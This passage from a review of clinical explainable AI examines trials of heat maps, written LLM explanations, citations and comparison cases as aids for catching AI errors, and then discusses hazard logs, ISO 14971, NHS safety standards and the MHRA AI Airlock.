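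The 83% error detection rate is far higher than any in Prinster's trial, but this doesn't show that the explanations worked, because every doctor saw them. The recommended doses were extreme, the doctors had already chosen their own doses, and they knew that nobody had tested the tool on patients in real time. A doctor who has just decided on a small dose of noradrenaline can notice that the tool recommends a very large one without reading a list of factors.

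Eye-tracking glasses gave usable results for 19 of the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that these doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

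The doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often after an unsafe recommendation. They seem to have noticed that the dose was wrong without investigating why the AI had recommended it. But the study was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations, and a doctor may look at an explanation without using it. The doctors' ratings of each explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

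### Newer studies that agree

The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers research up to November 2025, and the larger studies it includes mostly support the earlier findings. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. When the heat maps prompted a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the new decision was wrong 31% of the time.

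In another study, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. They were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest one, and found the more detailed ones harder to understand.

The most direct test of error detection involved 92 radiologists making 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical information reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. The hand-made design is partly an advantage for judging whether heat maps can work, because faults in an automatic heat-map method can't explain the result.

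In a smaller study, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases even though researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions. The rate was the same for every explanation format, so none seemed safer than the others.

Much of this evidence is weak. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. The review also covers only images, so it provides little evidence about the lists of factors that accompany risk scores. The sepsis experiments tested such lists with drug doses rather than risk scores, and the ImmunoScore study mainly measured comprehension.

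### The positive results

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the clearest recent success for heat maps, a 2026 mammography study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues. Six radiologists read 200 examinations first without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and heat maps, with at least a month between sessions. The AI advice placed each examination in a category of suspicion for cancer, and the researchers secretly moved it up or down by one category for 30% of the examinations.

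When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings without heat maps (36.1%) and 32 of 180 with them (17.8%). When they decided before seeing the altered advice, they wrongly changed their minds in 61 of 180 readings without heat maps and 31 of 180 with them. The least experienced readers improved most in absolute terms. When they saw the advice first, they followed it 41.7% of the time without heat maps and 20% with them.

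This is a large effect on the right outcome, but the order of the sessions makes it hard to interpret. When the radiologists saw heat maps, they were reading the same examinations for the third time and had more experience with the AI, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. A stronger design would have given half of the radiologists heat maps in the second session and the other half in the third.

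The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped radiologists catch them. If they changed only the advice, the heat map would still have reflected the network's original calculation, so it might have suggested a different category from the advice. When a network makes a real mistake, the map and the advice come from the same faulty calculation, so they may not conflict.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy on 912 lung images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw heat maps, a fall from about 30 mistakes to one. They also read about 25% faster. But each radiologist read every image first without the map and then with it, so seeing the images twice could again explain some of the gain. The maps were also mostly accurate, with the hottest point inside the marked tumour 91% of the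 time, and the figures don't separate out the cases that the network got wrong.

Explanations that use examples have had some of the most encouraging results. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability, when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. The reviewers suggest that these designs work because the reader has to compare possibilities instead of just looking at a highlighted region.

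Examples could plausibly help clinicians catch errors, but the evidence is still thin. One study with 118 participants compared heat maps with altered images that would have changed the AI's prediction. The altered images did better, but the study measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, and its participants weren't experts. In Prinster's much larger trial with doctors, comparison images were no better than boxes marking parts of the scan when the AI's advice was wrong. Participants in the intensive-care simulation rated past cases the least useful of the four explanations. Examples may help mainly when they present a real alternative to the AI's answer rather than just illustrating it.

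### Four reasons why explanations may not help

One possible reason is that clinicians can't interpret the explanation. Jabbour thinks this is partly to blame, since a doctor has to understand both what heat maps represent and what a particular one shows. A doctor who doesn't know that bone density reveals age could see a yellow patch over the spine and miss its significance. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, which Ud Din and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias, the doctors often overestimated how well they understood the AI's explanations.

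Poor interpretation can't fully explain why clinicians missed errors, though. The boxes in Prinster's trial were easy to read, and doctors still got about three-quarters of the readings wrong when the advice was wrong. In Jabbour's trial, it is hard to tell whether clinicians misunderstood the maps or barely looked at them. Asking all of them what each map showed would have helped to settle this.

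A second reason could be that explanations make people more confident in the output, whether it is right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this by revealing an AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Their confidence still rose significantly when they saw the explanation. The quicker acceptance of wrong advice in Prinster's trial also fits this account.

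Jabbour's results make it unlikely that heat maps made the biased model's wrong outputs much more convincing in that setting. The confidence interval for how clinicians did with the heat maps, compared with without them, extends to only 2.7 points worse. The prediction alone may have already persuaded most of the people it could. In the first sepsis experiment, the list of factors also did not make doctors follow the AI more closely.

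One study, however, suggests that explanations can help. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians tried to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After they saw a wrong prediction, their average confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and by 0.056 without one. After a right prediction, it rose by 0.409 with an explanation and by 0.296 without one. A useful explanation should produce both of these differences, but the uncertainty around the averages is large.

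The third possibility is that explanations give busy people too much to process. The breast cancer study supports this, because accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread, and the explanation they trusted most also increased their mental effort.

Information overload may explain why crowded displays fail to help clinicians catch errors, but it probably doesn't explain why a single heat map or a short list of factors fails. Overload should slow clinicians down or make them less accurate even when the AI is right, and neither happened in several of the trials. The sepsis doctors averaged 83 seconds per patient with the list of factors and 79 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabbour's clinicians did slightly better with the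 standard model when they also saw its heat maps.

Finally, the explanation may have nothing to do with the error, as when a heat map highlights the right spot but the network has misread it. In the PET-CT study, one kind of explanation let radiologists check each spot the AI had marked as cancer, but not how the AI had used those spots to assign a stage, so mistakes in staging were harder to find than mistakes in the marks.

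Errors are even harder to catch when the AI misses a finding. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which radiologists found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They also spent less time looking at those cancers. The study tested suggestions rather than explanations, but a heat map is also unlikely to draw attention to a tumour that the network has overlooked.

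Jabbour's trial is the main difficulty for this account, since the maps did reveal what was wrong with the biased model. But learning that a model relied on the patient's age doesn't tell a doctor whether the patient has pneumonia. Clinicians who recognized the flaw could have ignored the model and judged the case alone, which would have brought accuracy back to about 73%. Accuracy reached only about 64%, so many clinicians either missed the flaw or could not disregard the prediction.

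The trials can rule out some simple accounts but can't measure how much each reason contributes. To measure this, researchers would need to give clinicians the same wrong outputs with no explanation, with an explanation that reveals the error, and with one that doesn't. They would also need to train some clinicians to read the explanations, vary how detailed the explanations are, and ask all the clinicians what the explanations showed.

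### What written cases leave out

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are prepared cases that a clinician judges on a screen. The information in a vignette is fixed, so the clinician can't repeat a blood test, ask the nurse a question or see how the patient looks an hour later. This may make explanations seem less useful than they are. Mrs Hale's alert helped because it gave the care worker a reason to fetch the scales, and a clinician judging a vignette can't make that kind of check.

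Other features of vignettes may make clinicians seem better at catching errors than they are in practice. Participants usually have no other patients waiting, and they know they are being studied. Errors are also unusually frequent: the advice was wrong in a quarter of Prinster's cases and at least 30% of Pesapane's, and unsafe in a third of the cases in the sepsis simulation. Participants who see an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert, but a radiologist whose software is wrong once a week may stop looking for mistakes.

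Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency doctors saw an AI's predictions with heat maps while interpreting chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. In another, diagnosis improved at three hospitals. The results may differ because of the specialty or the design of the tool, and neither study separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

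None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time, so it is unknown whether clinicians get better at reading heat maps with practice or gradually stop looking at them.

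## Do written explanations and cited sources help people catch errors?

Unlike a heat map, a written explanation can include the blood result behind a recommendation, list the alternatives or direct a doctor to a guideline. But it can also be a fluent argument for a wrong answer, using facts that are mostly true. Several recent experiments have measured how radiologists, family doctors and members of the public respond to such arguments.

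### Three formats for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from a 2024 version of the language model GPT-4, each in a different format. The table shows how accurate the model was in each format and how the radiologists responded.

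| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy from no AI, in percentage points | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

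The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. Some of the improvement probably came from the model, which was right about 16 of the 20 patients when the researchers prompted it to reason in steps, and 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. That is a difference of five percentage points, and the gap between the two groups of radiologists was 7.2 points. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when they saw the reasoning.

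The researchers tried to adjust statistically for the difference in the model's accuracy, and the group with step-by-step reasoning still did better. They also compared the groups on only the patients the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. Among these patients, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. This comparison could miss a real benefit because it leaves out patients for whom the format changed whether the model was right.

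The ranked list was the most dangerous format when the model was wrong. Its first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients, and radiologists usually gave that diagnosis anyway. For three of the seven, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. That may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why radiologists passed over a correct diagnosis that was on the list. The error rates for the three formats come from only four, five and seven patients. The model made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been easier to spot than others.

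### Skin conditions judged by the public and by doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people with and without medical training. In one, 623 members of the public each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or an explanation by the language model GPT-4V, which was justifying predictions made by a separate program.

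| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right, in percentage points | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations therefore raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, they produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points. If the AI had been right about only half the photographs and people had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been about four points lower than without AI.

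In one case the program mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. Its written explanation covered the standard warning signs, including a claim that the two halves of the mole did not match. Someone without training could look at the photograph, see a slight asymmetry and feel that they had checked the explanation. According to Zewe's MIT news article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

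The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph. They could give up to three diagnoses. Seeing the AI's advice raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone and smallest with written explanations, although this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy barely changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them from the AI's errors.

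That conclusion is less secure than the finding about the public. Without AI, the doctors' first suggestion was correct only 11.5% of the time. Each doctor saw two or three wrong predictions, so if they were equally accurate on those photographs, the whole group would have had only about 44 correct answers that the wrong predictions could change. The study counted correct answers, so a doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have looked unaffected.

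The researchers recruited 320 medical students to compare levels of training on the same task. A higher proportion of students than doctors were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but a student who didn't know the answers would also count as deferential.

Written explanations did have one benefit. The doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). This matters because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague.

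### What is known about carers

Neither the public's results nor the doctors' results in this experiment are a reliable guide to how carers would behave, even though most carers, like the public, have no medical training. The participants were judging a stranger's mole from a photograph, with no history and nothing to compare it with. The care worker who looks after Mrs Hale had helped her dress that morning and could weigh her. This might make him better at catching an error, at least when the explanation mentions something he can check. He might also be more easily persuaded, because he is responsible for her and afraid of missing an illness.

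There is little direct evidence about carers, and most of it concerns their opinions. *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025) reports interviews with people who care for someone with dementia and who tried a chatbot called Carey. They said they wanted such a tool for times when they could not reach friends, family or an expert, or did not want to burden them. If the chatbot were wrong then, they might have nobody to ask for a second opinion. The paper discusses overreliance as a concern but does not test whether carers would notice a wrong answer.

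Participants in another dementia-care study, *CareMirror* (2026), worried that an invented or misread detail in an AI summary of how a carer is coping could change how a clinician understood the carer. Carers are the best people to check these summaries because the summaries describe their own lives. The paper recommends letting carers decide what to share, with whom and when. If they could also read and correct the summary before it went to the clinician, they might catch such mistakes.

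*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, suggests that AI should instead help patients describe, before an appointment, what they have noticed, what they have learned and what is still uncertain. This would suit carers too, since they have often observed things the doctor has not, but the proposal has not been tested.

A useful trial would give care workers real and false alerts about residents they know, some with explanations and some without. Researchers could then count how often staff repeated a measurement, caught a false alert or dismissed a real one.

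### Whether displayed reasoning encourages deference

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that companies should not present a model's step-by-step reasoning as an explanation at all. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Displayed reasoning resembles a person thinking aloud, with phrases about assuming, reconsidering and concluding.
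2. This leads users to treat the system as something that can think and judge.
3. Users also tend to believe that computers are more objective and capable than people.
4. The two beliefs together make it seem sensible to let the system decide.

Lack and colleagues argue that seeing something as a thinker isn't enough to make people defer to it, since most of us would not ask just any human being to calculate a drug dose. People also have to believe that it knows better than they do. Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons and using AI training courses to warn against it.

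The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. It cites good evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful and that various kinds of explanation can increase reliance on wrong advice. It also cites a study of pediatricians and other clinicians in which many participants failed to notice that two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted established medical facts, some participants thought the model must know something they didn't.

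However, this evidence doesn't show that human-sounding reasoning makes people defer. Much of it concerns heat maps and other explanations that don't resemble a person thinking. The idea that the wording of the reasoning leads people to believe the system has superior judgement is a conjecture, and Lack and colleagues state that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Researchers could test the conjecture by giving people the same wrong answer with conversational reasoning, with the same steps in impersonal language, and with no reasoning.

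Spitzer's experiment is the closest to such a test, and its radiologists did not follow wrong diagnoses more often when they saw the reasoning. But there were only four wrong diagnoses in that group, too few to rule out an effect. Xu's results from the public support the argument more strongly, so there is a better case for withholding persuasive reasoning from lay users than from specialists. Withholding it from everyone would also have a downside, because even an unfaithful reason can give a GP a result to look up or a daughter a question to ask.

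### Evidence beside the answer

If the danger of a written explanation is that people accept it without checking, one remedy is to make the evidence easy to consult. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this with 208 members of the public, who assessed eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Participants chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

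One group saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. On the same screen, everyone could open the two documents that the system had used as evidence.

| What people saw | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
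| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Verdict and percentage only | 73% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether written explanations helped people reject wrong verdicts or made them more gullible. Written explanations did reduce checking. Without them, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups that had them. Participants who trusted the system more tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the evidence.

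Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept people critical. This is plausible because 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim and only three people never opened any. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would do without them. The option to "do more research" may also have made it easy to be cautious. Participants declined 27% of correct verdicts, and a GP who did further research on that share of correct recommendations would soon fall behind schedule.

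People check evidence far less when it is behind a link. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on a source for only 22% to 28% of answers, and another, on health questions, in which they did so for about 7%. Lack and colleagues cite research on Google's AI summaries in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked on a source. These figures suggest that people are more likely to read a passage on the same screen than one on another website. However, they come from the public and from different tasks, so they don't show how often clinicians open citations.

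Reading also takes time. Participants needed about half an hour for the eight claims, the instructions and a questionnaire. Some treated evidence as more credible because it contained statistics, although the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*MedCite* (2025) presents a system that adds citations to medical answers, both to make the system more credible and to let users verify its answers. But citations can add credibility even if nobody checks them. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which citations increased people's trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

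The most detailed evidence on doctors comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. In their experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

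The physicians judged that only 61% of individual sources supported CORA's answers, though about 80% of answers had at least one supportive source. Source support was a useful signal of accuracy, because CORA was right 93% of the time when at least one source supported its answer and 66% of the time when none did.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after the physicians saw CORA's answers. The researchers then separately examined cases where CORA and the physician had disagreed and one of them was right.

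| | Physician thought a source supported CORA | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think many of these sources were about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question. For example, a page on urinary infections in older women might seem to support an antibiotic without mentioning the level of kidney function at which the drug becomes unsuitable.

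The contrast is large, but it comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which sources looked supportive. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the effect the citations caused. The study also required physicians to rate every source and highlighted the relevant sentences for them. In an ordinary clinic, a doctor might never open the source or might miss the relevant sentence.

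Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system should warn the user when its search found little, and should distinguish sources that prove an answer from those merely on the same subject. The second suggestion would be valuable but hard to carry out, because the system would have to assess its evidence correctly in the cases where it had got the answer wrong.

### Retrieved comparison cases

Some designs try to make checking part of the task. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes one that shows the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays that physicians have labelled with that diagnosis. The doctor has to compare them with the patient's X-ray and decide whether they match. The images come straight from a labelled collection, so the doctor doesn't have to trust a second program to explain the AI's diagnosis.

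The researchers tested the design on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, and the AI was right about two-thirds of them.

| What physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis with heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis with four labelled X-rays | 69% | 27% |

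The labelled X-rays made no difference when the AI was wrong, and their small advantage when it was right could be due to chance. Physicians were also no less accurate with wrong advice than with no AI, so there is little sign in this experiment that the advice misled them. The cases the AI got wrong seem to have been hard for everyone.

The design retrieves examples only of the diagnosis the AI has chosen, which may be a weakness. If the AI mistakes fluid around the lung for an enlarged heart, the doctor sees four enlarged hearts and has to remember what fluid looks like. Adding examples of the next most likely diagnosis would give her something to compare. Xu and colleagues also recommend showing the public similar images because these encourage comparison, but when the AI was wrong in their own experiment, people lost more accuracy with similar images than with the prediction alone. Solomon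 and colleagues did not report how long the comparisons took.

### Asking for a judgement first

Another design hides the AI's answer until the user has examined the patient or scan and recorded their own. This is meant to help users notice when they disagree with the AI, because someone who sees its answer first may look only for signs that it is right.

Xu and colleagues had half of their participants decide before seeing the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both groups, for the public and for doctors. But among doctors who saw written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Among the public it was about eight points higher on average, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues recommend asking people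 for their own judgement first, but their evidence that this changes how people rely on AI is stronger than their evidence that it improves decisions.

Other studies suggest that deciding first offers limited protection. In Pesapane's mammography study, radiologists without heat maps followed altered advice about equally often whether or not they had decided first. Chanda's physicians had all committed to an answer, yet they abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. Deciding first may also make doctors harder to correct. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much less if they arrived after the doctor had formed a theory.

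Clinicians would have to assess every case unaided. This adds little work for a radiologist who would study the scan anyway, but it adds an hour for a nurse who receives 30 alerts in a shift and needs two minutes to assess each patient. A shorter version might suit carers. Before seeing Mrs Hale's score, the care worker could answer a question on the tablet about whether she seems different from last week. That would take a few seconds and record an observation the program lacks, although only a trial could show whether it makes him more likely to question a false alert.

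### Linking a summary to the record

AI summaries of long records need a different kind of check, because the reader often has no prior opinion to compare them with. A summary can link each sentence to the entry it came from. For example, a nurse who reads that a GP raised a patient's diuretic dose ten days ago can select the sentence and see the GP's note beside it.

Warren's participants opened most of the evidence when it was on the same screen, so a patient record summary should probably show the original note next to the sentence that cites it, not in another window. Chanda's findings suggest that a nurse might see a note about diuretics and assume it supports the sentence, even if the note records a plan to raise the dose and the GP later abandoned that plan. Neither study tested summaries of patient records, so the effect of citations on error detection in them remains uncertain.

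Checking every sentence against its source would be slow. At ten seconds each, a 20-sentence summary would take the nurse more than three minutes. She could check only the sentences that affect today's decision, such as those about allergies, current medicines and recent dose changes.

Links can't show what a summary has left out. If the summary omits a penicillin allergy, there is no sentence about it for the reader to select. Links also can't correct errors in the record itself. If a summary said that Mrs Hale weighed 52.4 kg on Monday, the link would lead to Monday's entry, which would show the same figure even if it had been recorded wrongly.

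## Explainability in hazard logs, standards and regulation

Before selling the care-home alert, its manufacturer has to record in a hazard log what could go wrong and what will prevent it. Explanations can appear in the log in three ways. A missing or unclear explanation can cause a hazard, because it lets an error go unnoticed. An explanation can be a risk control, if the manufacturer expects it to help somebody catch an error. A misleading explanation can be a hazard.

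The invented entries below show one of each for Mrs Hale's alert, using the five-step scales common in NHS hazard logs. Severity runs from minor through significant, considerable and major to catastrophic, and likelihood from very low to very high.

| | Missing explanation as a cause | Explanation as a control | Misleading explanation as a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A falsely low score | A falsely high score | A wrong reason beside a correct score |
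| Cause | Nobody weighed Mrs Hale this week. The program reused an old weight, and the screen doesn't show this. | Someone typed 52.4 kg instead of 58.4 kg. | The program adds "possible dehydration" whenever weight falls, but she has a chest infection. |
| Harm | Fluid builds up unnoticed, and she could die. | The GP cuts the diuretic dose, and she becomes breathless. | The GP treats dehydration while the infection gets worse, and she could die. |
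| Control | Withhold the score until someone enters a current weight. | Show both weights with their dates and ask for a repeat weighing. | Remove suggested causes and show only the readings. |
| Severity | Major | Considerable | Major |
| Likelihood without the control | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Likelihood with the control | Very low | Medium, until a trial shows that staff catch the error | Very low |

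A note reading "last weighed 12 days ago" would make the falsely low score easier to question. Withholding the score is safer because it works even if nobody reads the note.

For the repeat weighing to work, the care worker has to notice the request, weigh Mrs Hale and enter the right figure, and the GP has to wait for the result. If each of these four steps happens nine times in ten, the control works only about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66). The manufacturer therefore shouldn't lower the likelihood just because the explanation is on the screen. It shouldn't lower the severity either, because cutting the diuretic does the same damage whether or not the GP saw a reason.

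The wrong reason needs its own entry in the hazard log because tests of the score would never reveal it. Mrs Hale is at high risk, so the program would pass those tests, but the GP would still treat the wrong illness.

One explanation can also belong in two hazard log entries. "Weight down 6.2 kg" might prompt the care worker to fetch the scales, but it also made the false alert more convincing to the GP.

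### ISO 14971 and its guide for machine learning

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how severe and how probable each harm is, and compares the risk with criteria it has set in advance. It then controls the risks that are too high and keeps reviewing them after the device goes on sale. The standard leaves the manufacturer to define acceptable risk.

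It sets an order of preference for controls. The manufacturer should first make the design safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information and training for users. A list of factors is information, so it shouldn't be the main control if the software could block the error with a protective measure, such as rejecting an unlikely weight.

The manufacturer also has to verify that each control is in place and that it works. A screenshot proves that the list of factors is on the screen, but only evidence about users can show that the list works as a control. Finally, the manufacturer must check whether a control creates new hazards, and should record persuasive but wrong explanations in the hazard log as one of them.

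BS/AAMI 34971:2023 is a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), summarises it in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. In this summary, the guide defines explainability as a system's ability to present the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. Explanations should suit their audience and, where possible, include the weight of each factor.

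This definition covers the factors that influence a decision, so it is close to faithfulness. But an explanation could meet the definition without helping anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones, as when Shapley values attribute 43 points to a mistyped weight.

When a system is too opaque to explain fully, the guide calls for justifications and suitable mitigations. A justification is a reason for using the opaque system, not evidence that a particular output is correct. The maker of the eye-clinic program could justify using it by arguing that no readable model is as accurate, and mitigate the risk by sending patients with cataracts to a specialist. I think this is sensible, because the specialist's examination protects those patients even if nobody understands the program.

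British device law gives manufacturers little further help. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) acknowledges that the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not cover explainability. It also says the main usability standard does not fully address "explainability-driven over-reliance", where explanations make people trust a system too much.

### The NHS standards for manufacturers and care providers

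England has two further standards for health software, both mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Each requires a hazard log, a clinical safety case showing that the remaining risks are acceptable, and monitoring once the software is in use. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work.

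The two organisations keep separate logs because they know different things. The manufacturer can test whether carers understand the alert, but only the care home knows that agency staff cover the nights, have never met Mrs Hale and don't have a key to the room where the scales are. The request for a repeat weighing might therefore work during the day but not at night.

The 2018 versions of both standards assume that software always gives the same output for the same input. NHS England has opened a national review of the standards, which remain in force in the meantime. Neither standard specifies when a heat map or a list of factors counts as safety evidence.

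### A framework for explainability evidence

In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes filling this gap with the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework. At five checkpoints, the framework assigns explanation methods to the documents that safety officers and manufacturers already produce, without adding new ones.

| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Where it goes |
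|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Rankings of the model's most influential factors, with checks for bias | Hazard log |
| Validation | Explanations of single outputs, compared with clinical expectations | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Heat maps or written reasons, with a review of their usability | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | A summary linking the model's reasoning to the safety argument | Clinical safety case |
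| Monitoring after release | Changes in the explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

Gigiu suggests Shapley values and LIME for models that use tabular data, and heat maps for image models. For language models, the suggestions include tracing each statement to its source, showing which words had the most influence, and summarising the model's written reasoning.

In a simulated example of this process, a ranking of factors shows that a sepsis warning system relies heavily on age and white cell count and too little on breathing rate and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. The safety team records the risk of missing patients with unusual symptoms as a new hazard. After developers add data and retrain the model, the factors look better balanced and explanations of individual cases match what doctors would expect. Clinicians review some examples, and the team plans regular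 checks for changes in the explanations.

No hospital used this system, so the example shows how to complete the paperwork but not whether the method finds real faults or prevents harm. A better-balanced ranking doesn't prove that the retrained model is safer, so the team would still need to test whether it misses fewer patients with unusual symptoms.

The framework is most convincing for finding hazards. A global explanation exposed the asthma problem in the pneumonia model, and a safety officer who saw such a result could record a specific hazard in the log. The framework is weakest on validation, because checking that explanations match clinical expectations tests their plausibility more than their faithfulness, which is a particular danger with language models.

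Gigiu accepts that explanations may be unfaithful or incomplete and treats them as support for other evidence rather than as proof. However, the evidence listed for the five checkpoints does not include how many errors clinicians catch. A safety officer could therefore complete every checkpoint without knowing whether the explanation works as a control.

Anyone using the framework should also check its legal references. It cites Articles 61 and 62 of the EU AI Act for monitoring after release, but those numbers come from the 2021 draft. In the final Act, monitoring and incident reporting are in Articles 72 and 73.

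### The AI Airlock workshop

The MHRA tested some of these ideas on real products in the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators work through regulatory problems together. The pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025. It accepted five products from 40 applications, and four completed it. A second phase has followed.

On 18 March 2025 the MHRA held an online workshop on explainability for people from the NHS, industry, universities and other regulators. Participants agreed that developers, regulators, clinicians and patients need different explanations. This list did not include carers, although a care worker may have to act on an alert before any clinician sees it.

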